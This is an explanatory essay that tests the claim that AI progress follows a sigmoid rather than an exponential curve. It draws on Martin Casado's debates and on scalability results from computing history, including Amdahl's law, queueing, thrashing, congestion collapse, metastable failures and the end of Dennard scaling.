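# Sigmoidal versus parametric growth in computer systems, and what it means for forecasting AI

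## The claim and the curves it contrasts

Forecasters in computing often plot past performance, find a regular pattern and extend it. Exponential growth, which multiplies by a constant factor in each equal period, soon reaches very large numbers. A sigmoid, or S-curve, rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens towards a ceiling, so fitting one to much the same early data gives a modest forecast. The choice of curve matters a good deal for artificial intelligence, because predictions that AI will match or exceed people at most work usually assume that recent trends will continue for some years. Many proposals to regulate such systems before they exist make the same assumption.

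Martin Casado made the case for the sigmoid in 2024, in a conversation with the AI podcast host Nathan Labenz. Casado is a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Before that he ran physics simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, earned a doctorate in computer systems at Stanford and founded the networking company Nicira. At the time of the conversation he was campaigning against new AI regulation, and he offered his view of growth curves partly as an argument that it was unnecessary.

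### Casado's argument

In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, Labenz asked how powerful AI would become over the next two or three years. Casado answered that AI had progressed steadily for about 80 years, through its winters as well as its summers, and that he expected this to continue without any step change. He had learned from 30 years of building large distributed systems that capabilities are "not necessarily parametric", meaning that they don't always go up and to the right. Labenz then asked whether an AI assistant in 2027 could take his invitation to an event in New York and book the flight and hotel. Casado guessed that such agents would get about 80% of the way, and that people would then redesign websites to suit them. He said that the industry keeps finding itself early on a curve that seems exponential "but is actually a sigmoid", and later added, "I feel like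 everything is a sigmoid." He also said that AI models "are still computer systems", meaning that they are tools like earlier software and that governments should regulate them in the same way.

Several claims hold this position up, and any of them could fail without the others.

One is that returns diminish. Casado saw diminishing returns to both data and computing power "all across the board in these models". He pointed to scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error or score from its size, data or training compute, and said that each equal improvement takes roughly ten times the resources of the last. He did not mind whether people called that relation logarithmic, exponential or a power law, but the difference matters for whether growth has a ceiling. A logarithm, or a power law with a small exponent, yields less for each added unit of resources but never levels off.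 Diminishing returns therefore produce a sigmoid only if something else stops the growth, although they do make further progress take more resources.

Casado also holds that the world is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare cases together make up a large share of the total. In internet search, his example, perhaps 90% of all queries are common ones, but most distinct queries are rare. A system can therefore handle most of a day's traffic and still fail on most of the distinct things people ask for. He thought this explained why self-driving cars were slow to arrive and why chatbots that answer support tickets disappointed.

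Casado made his claim about runaway growth when Labenz mentioned gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a whole population. Casado agreed that a single mechanism with massive destructive power would deserve special treatment. A nuclear bomb past criticality grows exponentially, he said, and so does anything that replicates biologically, but "That has not been the case with the computer systems." He meant growth that feeds itself, as opposed to steady improvement that engineers sustain by spending more each year. But he overstated his claim, because earlier in the same conversation he had brought up the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet in 1988. Each computer infected by a worm infects others until few vulnerable ones remain, so computers have shown runaway growth, although a worm's growth ends in a sigmoid. Casado needs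 the narrower claim that no computer system has raised its own ability in this way, which is what people dispute when they argue about self-improving AI.

Casado's last argument draws on his years in simulation, and it is the only one that gives a reason for a ceiling at a particular level. Much of the world is non-linear, so small errors grow and predictions break down. He said that decades of work on simulation had not carried forecasts of the climate past 15 days, and that learned models use computing power less efficiently than purpose-written simulation code. Language models learn from text, in which people have already reduced the world to concepts. Casado concluded that a model trained on the written record could do roughly what an average person would have done, and he saw no sign that it could cope with anything new. He made an exception for closed domains with fixed rules, such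 as chess and arithmetic, where he granted that machines far surpass people.

Liron Shapira, in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, objected that Casado had drawn this boundary after the fact, counting content creation and emotional connection as things AI could do because models had started doing them, and general knowledge work as hard because models could not yet do it. Shapira argued that nobody would have sorted them that way five years earlier. The objection is fair, because someone who predicts a sigmoid without fixing the ceiling can accommodate any further progress by raising the ceiling.

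### Labenz's replies

Labenz agreed that AI would probably level off at some point, but he disagreed about what would follow.

Labenz described himself as "a big believer in threshold effects". A threshold is a value of an input at which a system's behaviour or usefulness changes abruptly. Labenz said that what a model can do in practice sometimes leaps even if its underlying capability rises smoothly. Casado agreed, and gave an early victory in a race for driverless vehicles as an example. Thresholds complicate both men's positions, because a flattening curve may still cross the threshold that matters to users, while a steep one may stay below it for years.

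Labenz also replied that he had "a hard time imagining" that AI would level off before surpassing what people can achieve. He recalled the joke about two men who meet a bear, in which one man only has to outrun the other. AI could have a ceiling at ten times human ability, which would offer little comfort to anyone worried about losing control of it.

Casado answered that this depends on how one sees the universe, since no body of data short of the universe itself can predict all of it. Labenz replied that people don't simulate the universe either. They look at their surroundings, remember their goal and choose the next step, and a machine that chose somewhat better at each step would be more effective than a person. Casado insisted that acting in the physical world does require simulating it, including the flight of a thrown rock. That may be true, but human brains manage whatever simulation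 is needed, so the requirement doesn't by itself limit machines to the human level.

### Four families of curve

The two men used terms that have exact definitions, which clear up part of their disagreement. Below, x is whatever increases (time, money, machines) and y is the result.

An exponential follows y = a × 2^(x/d), where a is the starting value and d is the doubling time. Each additional d units of x doubles y, however large y already is.

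A power law has the form y = c × x^k, so multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. If k = 2, doubling x quadruples y. If k = ½, x has to quadruple for y to double, so returns diminish, but y has no ceiling.

A logistic curve, the usual example of a sigmoid, follows y = K / (1 + 2^((m − x)/d)), where K is the ceiling, d is the doubling time in the early stage, and m is the inflection point, where the curve is steepest and y is half of K. The speed of growth is proportional to y × (1 − y/K). While y is small compared with K, 1 − y/K is close to one and the curve is almost exactly exponential. The proportional growth rate falls to half its original value when y reaches half the ceiling, and to almost zero near the ceiling.

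A step function has one value, y = L, when x is below a threshold s, and another, y = H, when x is at or above s.

The table gives one example of each family: the exponential 2^x, the power law x², a logistic curve with a ceiling of 256 and an inflection point at x = 8, and a step from 0 to 256 at x = 8.

| x | Exponential | Power law | Logistic | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 0 |
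| 4 | 16 | 16 | 15.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 | 51.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 256 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 144 | 240.9 | 256 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 256 | 255.0 | 256 |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | 1,024 | 256.0 | 256 |

At x = 2 and x = 4 the three smooth curves are nearly the same. By x = 16 the exponential is about 256 times as large as the other two. The power law and the logistic curve happen to meet there, but the logistic curve has levelled off, while the power law will quadruple by x = 32.

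### Two meanings of "parametric"

To a statistician, a parametric model is a formula with a fixed number of adjustable constants. The exponential and the power law have two each, while the logistic curve and the step have three. All four are parametric in this sense, the sigmoid included. The statistician's contrast is with methods such as kernel smoothing, which draw a curve by averaging nearby data points and offer little guidance where there are no points nearby. (Casado describes language models as doing kernel smoothing, and for that reason expects them to be least accurate where data are rare.)

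Casado was using "parametric" more loosely. In this debate, a parametric trend is a smooth curve with no upper limit, such as an exponential or a power law, whose fixed parameters people expect to hold beyond the data. He has two separate doubts about that expectation.

An exponential forecast can fail because growth nears a ceiling or because the constants in the formula change. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year for eight years, then every two years. By year 16 it has reached 4,096, while the original formula gave 65,536. The forecast is 16 times too high, even though growth never stopped or approached a limit. Constants can also change in ways that sustain growth. A new technology may raise the ceiling just as the old technology nears its limit, and a series of such replacements, or stacked S-curves, can look exponential for a long time. So showing that a particular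 technology must level off is not enough to show that the overall trend will.

### Four relations that the debate runs together

People who argue about "growth" in computing often have different curves in mind, each relating a different pair of quantities. Four of these pairs come up repeatedly.

- Throughput against system size. An engineer adds processors or servers and measures how many jobs the whole system completes per second.
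- Performance against calendar time. An analyst plots the best machine or program of each year, so that the line absorbs every new design and every increase in spending along the way.
- Model score against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Scaling laws belong here.
- Share of cases handled against effort. A company counts how many of the requests it receives its system can deal with, as the company spends more on improving it.

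Casado knows throughput well from his work. His remark about tenfold costs concerns scores and compute, his search queries concern the share of cases, and the bomb and the germ concern growth over time. These are different relationships, but in his answer about booking a trip he moved from sigmoids to heavy tails to the cost of scaling within a few sentences, as though each confirmed the others. Forecasters on the other side make a similar jump when they treat a trend over calendar time as a property of the technology.

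To turn a relation between performance and compute into one between performance and time, we also need to know how fast compute grows. Suppose a model gains ten points on a test for every tenfold increase in training compute, a steeply diminishing return. If developers increase compute tenfold every two years, the score still rises by a steady five points a year, and an analyst who looks only at dates will see no slowdown. If money then runs short and a tenfold increase takes four years, the score rises half as fast, even though the models and the scaling law haven't changed. Casado's point about costs is thus a prediction about calendar time only when combined with a view about how long investors will keep paying.

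### What the axes do to the same data

Even with the relation settled, the same results can look like any of the disputed curves, depending on the measure. For example, a system might fail at half the tasks people give it, with its failure rate halving every year.

| Year | Failure rate | Success rate | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 4 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 8 |
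| 3 | 6.3% | 93.8% | 16 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 32 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 64 |

A chart of the success rate flattens out. The system gains 25 percentage points in the first year and less than two in the fifth, so a reader could easily conclude that progress was over. A chart of tasks per failure rises more and more steeply, because the number doubles each year. On a logarithmic axis, where each gridline marks a doubling, tasks per failure becomes a straight line.

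The success rate flattens because a percentage cannot pass 100, so the flattening is not evidence of a limit in the technology. The chart of tasks per failure, though, keeps its explosive shape only if the failure rate keeps halving. If the system can never do 2% of tasks, its success rate levels off at 98%, which is hard to distinguish on an ordinary chart from the success rate of a system that keeps improving. But its tasks per failure level off at 50, while the improving system passes 1,000 by year 9. A real ceiling is therefore easiest to see on the chart of tasks per failure, once enough time has passed to collect the data.

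The right measure depends on the purpose. A firm that pays a person to clear up after each failure will care about tasks per failure. Assessing Casado's worry about rare cases requires a third measure, the success rate across distinct kinds of task, counting each kind once.

### Casado's position since 2024

Casado has returned to the subject several times, and his emphasis has shifted. *Bitter Economics* (2025) started from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that the AI methods which win are those that make the most direct use of computing power. Casado argued that traditional software projects had never been able to absorb large sums quickly, because adding engineers added complexity. Small AI teams now could, and their systems became more powerful as they received more data and money. He wrote that a very broad class of technical problems had become "simply a matter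 of economics", whether or not a single model ever amounted to general intelligence. He repeated his earlier reservation only in the last line, saying that this would hold "until we hit the next wall of complexity", without saying where that wall was.

Two months later, he attributed the current constraints more to regulation of power, data centres and the expansion of computing than to technical limits, according to a16z's *Martin Casado on the Demand Forces Behind AI* (2026).

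Casado restated the claim most clearly in February 2026, in Latent Space's *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*, where he described two possible futures. In one, the models generalise so well that if a developer spends three times more on training, the next model takes over everything built on top of it. In the other, AI is "normal software", the universe is complicated, and the market splits among many suppliers. He said "Nobody knows the answer", though in 2024 he had treated something like the second future as the way the universe tends to work.

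He had also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about generality. In 2024 he had argued that a model good at one thing would probably not solve a different problem. By 2026 he had watched a series of specialised coding models fail, and noticed how much of his own work with an AI programmer involved legal compliance, web searches and general conversation. He concluded that "there's no such thing as a coding model", because a model that is good at coding has to be good at everything. This is his largest substantive change, since his earlier argument relied heavily on each success being narrow. His remaining doubts were largely financial. By his reading of the companies' numbers, sales covered the cost of training the last model but not the next one, so many developers were borrowing against the future and would eventually have to slow down.

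His enthusiasm for AI as a market is a separate matter. *Cursor + SpaceXAI* (Wang, Bornstein and Casado, 2026) puts AI coding at about 1% of the way there. That figure is an estimate of how much of the market companies had reached, and it is not evidence of where models are on a capability curve.

In a 2026 interview reported by the newsletter The AI Corner, Casado rejected the word "recursive" for self-improvement, reserving it for a system that makes a wholesale copy of itself. He prefers "autocatalytic", meaning "using the thing to help you make that thing faster, as a tool". The term comes from chemistry, where it describes a reaction whose product speeds up its own formation. The speed of the reaction is proportional to the amount of product multiplied by the amount of raw material left. When the total of the two is fixed, this gives a logistic curve. Growth is exponential at first,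 through the kind of feedback that Casado said in 2024 computers had never shown, and levels off as the raw material runs out. Taken literally, the term therefore implies both self-feeding growth at the start and a ceiling, whose height depends on how much capital, data and computing power is available.

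## Contention, queues and collapse in a single system

Casado's suspicion of smooth growth comes from building large distributed systems, in which many computers share the work. Engineers who run such systems have long plotted how throughput changes as they add machines or traffic but keep the design the same. Some of these curves flatten, some turn downwards and some drop suddenly, and fairly simple arithmetic explains most of them.

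### Work that does not divide

Suppose a program takes an hour on one processor. Any number of processors can share 95% of the work, but the other 5% has to run in sequence. With 100 processors, the 57 minutes of divisible work shrink to 34 seconds, but the sequential work still takes three minutes. The program finishes in about three and a half minutes, which is 16.8 times faster. Even with unlimited processors it would need those three minutes, so it can never run more than 20 times faster.

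In general, let s be the share of the original running time that is sequential, or serial, and let N be the number of processors. The running time falls from T to sT + (1 − s)T/N. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N),

which approaches a ceiling of 1/s as N grows. This is Amdahl's law, after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in words and left the formula to others. Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, a conference paper from 1967, estimated that 40% of the instructions in production runs went on "housekeeping", meaning the management of data, and that this work was probably sequential. He thought a dedicated machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then hold a parallel computer to between five and seven times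 the speed of a sequential one.

The speedup curve has a ceiling but no slow start when plotted against the number of processors, so it isn't a sigmoid. In the 95% example, the first ten processors give a speedup of 6.9, and the next 90 add only 9.9. But if the owner doubles the number of processors every year, the speedup plotted against time is exactly a logistic curve, with a ceiling of 20 and an inflection point at 19 processors, where the speedup is 10. Exponential growth in hardware therefore produces sigmoidal growth in speedup over time when a fixed part of the job can't use the added processors.

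The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 small programming jobs, assigned in advance to limit coordination problems. Amdahl's formula limited five agents to a speedup of about 3.6 when 18 of the jobs were independent, and about 1.2 when 16 of them depended on one another. The formula held as an upper bound. Teams gained most on the highly parallel sets and almost nothing on the highly serial ones. Even on the highly parallel sets, teams built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the bound. The experiment measured how long teams took to finish, not whether a team can solve a problem that defeats a single agent.

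### A larger job for a larger machine

Amdahl's formula assumes the job stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that hardly anyone uses computers that way outside academic research. People who get a more powerful machine usually give it a bigger problem, such as a physical simulation with a finer grid or more time steps. The parallel part of the work then grows, while the serial part, which includes loading the program and reading in data, stays about the same.

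Gustafson supported this with results from Sandia National Laboratories. Three programs there, which simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid, had serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula would limit these programs to speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on Sandia's 1,024-processor machine. The Sandia team achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 by enlarging the problems to suit the machine.

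To calculate such a speedup, let s′ be the serial share of the running time on a parallel machine with N processors. A single processor would have to do all the parallel work itself, so it would take s′ + (1 − s′)N times as long. If s′ is 5% and N is 100, the speedup is about 95, and it keeps rising linearly with N.

Amdahl's law still held after the Sandia team's work. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) recounts that major newspapers reported a breakthrough within days of the team winning a prize for the work, and that the coverage suggested the law had been overturned. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson defined the serial share as a fraction of the time on many processors, while Amdahl defined it as a fraction of the time on one. In the example just given, the serial work would take only about 0.05% of the time on a single processor, and Amdahl's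 formula with that figure also gives a speedup of 95. Gustafson and Amdahl agreed on the arithmetic but differed over which job people want done. A weather service that wants a more detailed forecast by the same deadline can keep benefiting from many more processors, as Gustafson described, but one that wants the existing forecast sooner will reach Amdahl's limit.

### When more machines do less work

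In both formulas an extra processor may be useless, but it never does harm. The performance analyst Neil Gunther added a cost that can make it harmful. Machines that change shared data have to keep their copies consistent, and in the worst case each machine must exchange updates with every other. Since N machines form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, this cost grows roughly with the square of their number. Gunther's Universal Scalability Law is

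C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1)),

where C(N) is throughput relative to one machine, a measures contention, or waiting for shared resources, and b measures the cost of keeping data consistent. If b is zero, this is Amdahl's law with a as the serial share. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, derived the formula from a model of a queue in which all the machines ask for the shared resource at once.

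C(N) peaks where the time per unit of work, 1/C(N), is smallest. This time equals (1 − a)/N + a − b + bN. The first term falls as machines share the work, and the last rises as they spend more time exchanging data. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at N = √((1 − a)/b). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.0001, the peak comes at about 97 machines. The table compares this case with Amdahl's law for a serial share of 5%, and with Gustafson's formula when the serial part takes up 5% of the time on the parallel machine.

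| Machines | Gustafson | Amdahl | Universal Scalability Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 47.6 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| 97 | 92.2 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 200 | 190 | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| 500 | 475 | 19.3 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 19.6 | 6.6 |

In the last column, a thousand machines do less work than ten, even though b is only 0.0001. With ten machines, the effect of b is too small to see at this precision.

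Gunther, Subramanyam and Parvu (2011), in *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores*, fitted the formula to memcached, a program that large websites use to keep frequently requested data in memory. They measured its throughput with up to 12 threads (streams of instructions that run side by side). For one version, the best fit was a = 0.0255 and b = 0.0210, which puts the peak at 6.8 threads. The measured throughput peaked between six and seven threads, then fell. On the fitted curve, throughput is about 3.4 times that of a single thread at the peak and about three times with 12 threads.

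Other programs behave very differently. In *Hadoop Superlinear Scalability*, Gunther, Puglia and Tomasette fitted the law to Varnish, which speeds up web servers, and found almost perfectly linear growth up to 400 processes. They also fitted it to ZooKeeper, whose servers must exchange votes to stay in agreement, and found that its throughput fell from the start.

The law has a worse record when engineers use it to forecast a peak beyond the loads they have tested. In the 2011 study, a Java business application scaled almost linearly up to 800 users, and a fit to those data put its peak at about 12,000. Data from heavier loads revealed a limit in the underlying Java software and lowered the estimate to about 2,000. In tests of Hadoop, which spreads data processing over a cluster of computers, the first forecast was too low, and further measurements raised the predicted peak from 48 computers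 to 95. Gunther and his co-authors argue that the model was not wrong in these cases, since the early data held no information about what came later, and they value it because it makes engineers explain the discrepancy. That is a fair defence when engineers can run another test, but a forecaster who could not would have been wrong by a factor of six for the Java application and two for Hadoop.

The Hadoop tests also showed how a poor baseline can distort a growth curve. Some clusters appeared to speed up by more than the number of computers added, with three computers working more than three times as fast as one. The single computer was slow because its only disk could not keep up, so tasks failed and had to restart. When the experimenters switched to computers with four disks each, the extra speedup almost disappeared.

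### Waiting near full load

Users can suffer long before throughput reaches its ceiling, because delay follows a different curve. Suppose one server handles requests in turn and needs an average service time S for each. Its load, ρ, is the fraction of the time that it is busy. If a new request finds Q others in the system on average, its response time R, which includes both waiting and service, is

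R = S + QS.

Little's law, a basic result in the theory of queues, says that Q equals the arrival rate multiplied by R. The arrival rate multiplied by S is the load, so QS = ρR. Substituting this gives R = S + ρR, and therefore

R = S / (1 − ρ).

Response time is thus twice the service time at 50% load, ten times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. If requests take ten milliseconds to serve on average, the server can handle at most 100 per second. Going from 90 to 99 requests per second raises throughput by 10% but lengthens the average response time from 0.1 seconds to 1 second. The derivation assumes that requests arrive at random and that service times are exponentially distributed, with many short jobs and a few long ones. Requests wait less when traffic is more regular, but response time still rises steeply as the load nears 100%.

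This delay grows without limit as the load approaches a fixed value, so its curve belongs to none of the families in the previous section. An exponential, by contrast, is finite at every load. The server's throughput equals the arrival rate until it reaches the ceiling, so an engineer who watched only throughput would see a straight line and no sign of the growing delay.

Language model servers show the same pattern. *LLMRunner* (2026) describes tests in which requests kept arriving at a chosen rate whether or not the server had finished earlier ones. With one class of prompts, increasing the rate from 30 to 120 requests per second raised the average response time only from about 300 to 500 milliseconds. With medium-length prompts, the server saturated at about 53 requests per second, and response times rose sharply from about one second.

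### Thrashing

In a queue, delay rises steeply but the server keeps working at full speed. In some designs, overload also reduces the amount of useful work. In *Thrashing*, Denning (1968) explained an early example in computers that ran several programs at once. These computers divided programs into blocks called pages and kept only some of them in main memory. A program that needed a missing page had to wait while the computer fetched it from slower storage, usually a rotating drum or disk.

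If a program needs a missing page in a fraction m of its memory references, and fetching a page takes as long as T references, the program spends a share 1/(1 + mT) of its time computing. Denning took T to be about 10,000 for the fastest drums. At that value, a program computes 50% of the time if one reference in 10,000 needs a missing page, 9% if one in 1,000 does, and 1% if one in 100 does.

Denning then asked what happens when n programs just fit into memory and the operator adds another of the same size. The new program takes space from all the others, so each program lacks about 1/(n + 1) of its pages. Suppose 50 programs each compute half the time, which keeps 25 processors busy. Adding one more raises the missing-page rate from one in 10,000 to about one in 50, and all 51 programs together then keep only about a quarter of one processor busy, a 99% drop in the work done. Denning called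 this "a complete collapse of service" and said that intuition would suggest a gradual decline. The memory shortage was also easy to misread because it left processors idle, and an operator who responded by admitting more programs would have made it worse.

Denning proposed running a program only if memory had room for its working set, the pages it had used recently, so that programs could not take pages from one another. He also proposed faster storage, which shortens the wait for each missing page. He cited a computer at Carnegie-Mellon University where engineers replaced the drum with a slower kind of core memory, cutting the time to fetch a page from ten milliseconds to one. Throughput rose roughly tenfold without a faster processor.

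### The internet in October 1986

The early internet collapsed in a similar way, although no single operator had overloaded it. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reported that in October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

The cause was how computers dealt with lost data. A computer sends data in packets and waits for an acknowledgement of each one. If none arrives before a timer runs out, it sends the packet again. As the queueing formula implies, delays on a busy network become long and erratic. Jacobson calculated that the standard method for setting the timer could cope only with loads of up to 30%. Above that level, computers started to resend packets that were merely late, and the copies lengthened the queues and delayed more packets. He called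 this "the network equivalent of pouring gasoline on a fire." In one recorded connection, only 35% of the available capacity carried useful data, and the sender transmitted some data five times.

Jacobson modeled the queue's length in each interval as the new traffic plus γ times its length in the previous interval, where γ reflects the leftover traffic and the resending it causes. If γ is greater than one, the queue grows exponentially. This is another case of the self-feeding growth that Casado said computer systems had not shown, though here the growth was in a backlog.

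Jacobson and his collaborator Mike Karels fixed the problem without adding capacity. They changed the timer to allow for how much delays vary, and made senders wait longer after each failed attempt. A new connection started with one packet in transit and doubled the number with every round trip, rather than sending a burst at once. After a loss, which usually meant congestion, the sender halved the number of packets in transit, then added about one per round trip until the next loss. The rules for starting a connection and for responding to congestion took about three lines of code each. In a test on a link with 20 kilobytes per second available, the new starting rule raised a connection's throughput from seven kilobytes per second to 16, and it would have come close to 20 if the connection had run longer.

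ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* says that the internet had 10,000 users in 1986 and that Jacobson's solution is still in use. Engineers have also kept improving it. *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* singles out TCP Vegas, a 1994 design that treats rising delay as an early warning of congestion instead of waiting for packets to be lost.

### Failures that outlast their cause

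Overload normally ends when the extra traffic goes away. In a metastable failure, it continues after its trigger has gone, because the system's response to the overload creates enough work to sustain it. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, having seen it over years of running such systems.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. A background task cuts its capacity to 600. Requests begin to time out, users' programs resend them, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but requests keep timing out and being resent. The load therefore stays at 1,400, and the service remains overloaded even though nothing is broken.

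So at 700 requests per second the service can be healthy or failed, depending on what happened earlier. No curve of performance against load can describe this, not even a step function, because a step reverses when the load returns to its old value. If every request is still sent twice, original requests have to fall below 500 per second before the service can catch up. Between 500 and 1,000, the service works normally but is vulnerable. Its throughput matches the arrival rate just as it does below 500, so you can't tell from a record of normal operation that the danger begins at 500.

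Operators accept this risk because it saves money. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, a database can answer 300 requests per second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the service can handle 3,000 per second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database, which becomes too overloaded to supply the answers that would refill the cache.

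Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Resent requests sustained more than half of these failures. Many lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by shedding load, for example by turning users away. The researchers searched specifically for this pattern and used their judgement where reports were vague, so their count can't show how common such failures are. Metastable failures caused at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, over a decade, which is better evidence of how common they are.

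Bronson and colleagues described these failures as black swans, with nothing in the past to suggest that they were possible. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) recommended their paper but thought it overstated the novelty, since people in control systems, health care and operations research knew such problems well. Later work partly supports him. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, used queueing models and simulations to predict the conditions under which an example service would be vulnerable, and Haeberlen (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, proposed a simple model for the same purpose. Such predictions rely on knowing how the system works, including its timeouts and retry rules, and could not have been made from a record of past throughput alone, however long.

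### Moving the limit

Each of these ceilings and collapses is specific to one design and one kind of work. *LLM-Driven Online Aggregation for Unstructured Text Analytics* (2026), for example, describes a system that uses language models to estimate statistics about large collections of text. Going from one model server to four made it 1.52 times faster on Amazon product data and 2.03 times faster on BBC news articles. Amdahl's formula closely fits the results for two, three and four servers with a serial share of about 53% for the Amazon task and 32% for the BBC task. Extrapolating from those shares gives ceilings of about 1.9 and 3.1 times the speed of one server, for the same software and hardware. But the paper attributes most of the shortfall to default settings for routing and grouping requests, so tuning those settings might remove the ceilings.

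Engineers traced Memcached's peak to two locks that every request had to obtain, one to reach the stored data and one to update the program's statistics. They divided the data into sections with separate locks and gave each thread its own statistics, which moved the peak from 22 threads to 48 on the Sun computer they used for testing. Performance still fell beyond the new peak. Communication between the parts of a system can also cause a downturn. *gLLM* (2025) compares three programs for running language models on many graphics processors. SGLang became slower as its processors were spread over several machines, because they spent so much time communicating, while the redesigned gLLM sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors.

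Redesign also has limits. Splitting a lock does not speed up a job in which each step needs the result of the one before, like the serial tasks that Mieczkowski and colleagues gave their agents. Such a job can finish sooner only if the steps get faster or a different method needs fewer of them. Jacobson's repair restored the capacity that the network was wasting, but the network still could not carry more data than its lines allowed.

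Amdahl expected engineers to keep getting past such obstacles, at least in single processors. He wrote that it was hard to foresee how they would do it, and that "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks", but that they had always managed it before. He used the limit now named after him to argue for single processors, whose performance he expected to follow a power law. Data on existing computers suggested that performance rose with the square of cost, so he argued that doubling the hardware in a single processor should quadruple its performance, while two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and deliver only 1.8 times the performance.

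## Decades of hardware and algorithms: limits and replacements

When engineers exhaust one design, they usually move to another, so an industry's record spans many designs. Computing has some of the longest such records. A few of its trends stopped within a couple of years, while others have continued for half a century. Researchers who test forecasting methods on past data disagree about which kind of curve works best.

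### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor's clock sets how many steps its circuits take each second. From 1993 to 2001, the top clock speed of Intel's Pentium processors rose from 66 million cycles per second (66 megahertz) to 2 billion (2 gigahertz), doubling about every 20 months. Smaller transistors made this possible. In 1974, the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues had set out a rule that explains why the chips did not overheat.

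The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. In Dennard scaling, engineers shrink every length on a chip, for example to 70%, and lower the voltage in the same proportion. Each transistor then takes up half the area, has 70% of the capacitance and can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip runs faster and produces no more heat.

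This scaling works only while the supply voltage keeps falling. A transistor is a switch that turns on at a certain voltage, and it leaks a little current even when it is off. Lowering the supply voltage requires lowering the switching voltage, which increases leakage exponentially, roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt. By the early 2000s, leakage accounted for a large part of a chip's power. Supply voltages had fallen from five volts to little more than one, and they have stayed near one volt since. The table compares the effects of each new generation of smaller transistors with and without the fall in voltage.

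| Change per generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Heat per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

At a fixed voltage, five generations of rising clock speeds would multiply the heat per unit area by 32. Even at a constant clock speed, it grows by 40% per generation if every transistor is working, so designers have to leave parts of a modern chip idle or slow at any moment.

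In the conference talk *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Patrick Gelsinger (2001), then a senior Intel executive, warned that power limits threatened the way Intel and others had been using transistors, although growth in transistor numbers looked healthy for another decade. The Register (2001) reported his admission that Intel had sacrificed efficiency to reach higher frequencies, and his doubt that anyone knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip. In November of that year, Intel (2001) announced a new transistor design that was supposed to remove such barriers.

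Intel still expected to ship processors running at 10 to 20 gigahertz by the end of the decade, according to Design & Reuse's *Intel to describe functional blocks to enable 4.5- and 6-GHz processors*, a trade report from the early 2000s. This was far too optimistic, even though it allowed for a considerable slowdown from the pace of 1993 to 2001, which would have taken clock speeds past 60 gigahertz by 2010. The Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version, and its desktop processors were still below 4 gigahertz in 2010. Twenty years after the stall, Intel's fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts.

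A curve fitted to clock speeds in 2001 would have shown almost no sign of a ceiling. The evidence of a limit was in the figures for voltage and heat, which Gelsinger read correctly. Intel's forecast was wrong because the company assumed that engineers would get around the limit, as they had many times before.

### What kept growing

Moore's law began as a 1965 prediction by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Nvidia's Rubin, an AI processor announced in January 2026, has 336 billion, split evenly between two pieces of silicon. The number per piece doubled about every two years both from 1971 to 2000 and from 2000 to 2026, although some of the later growth came from making chips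 larger.

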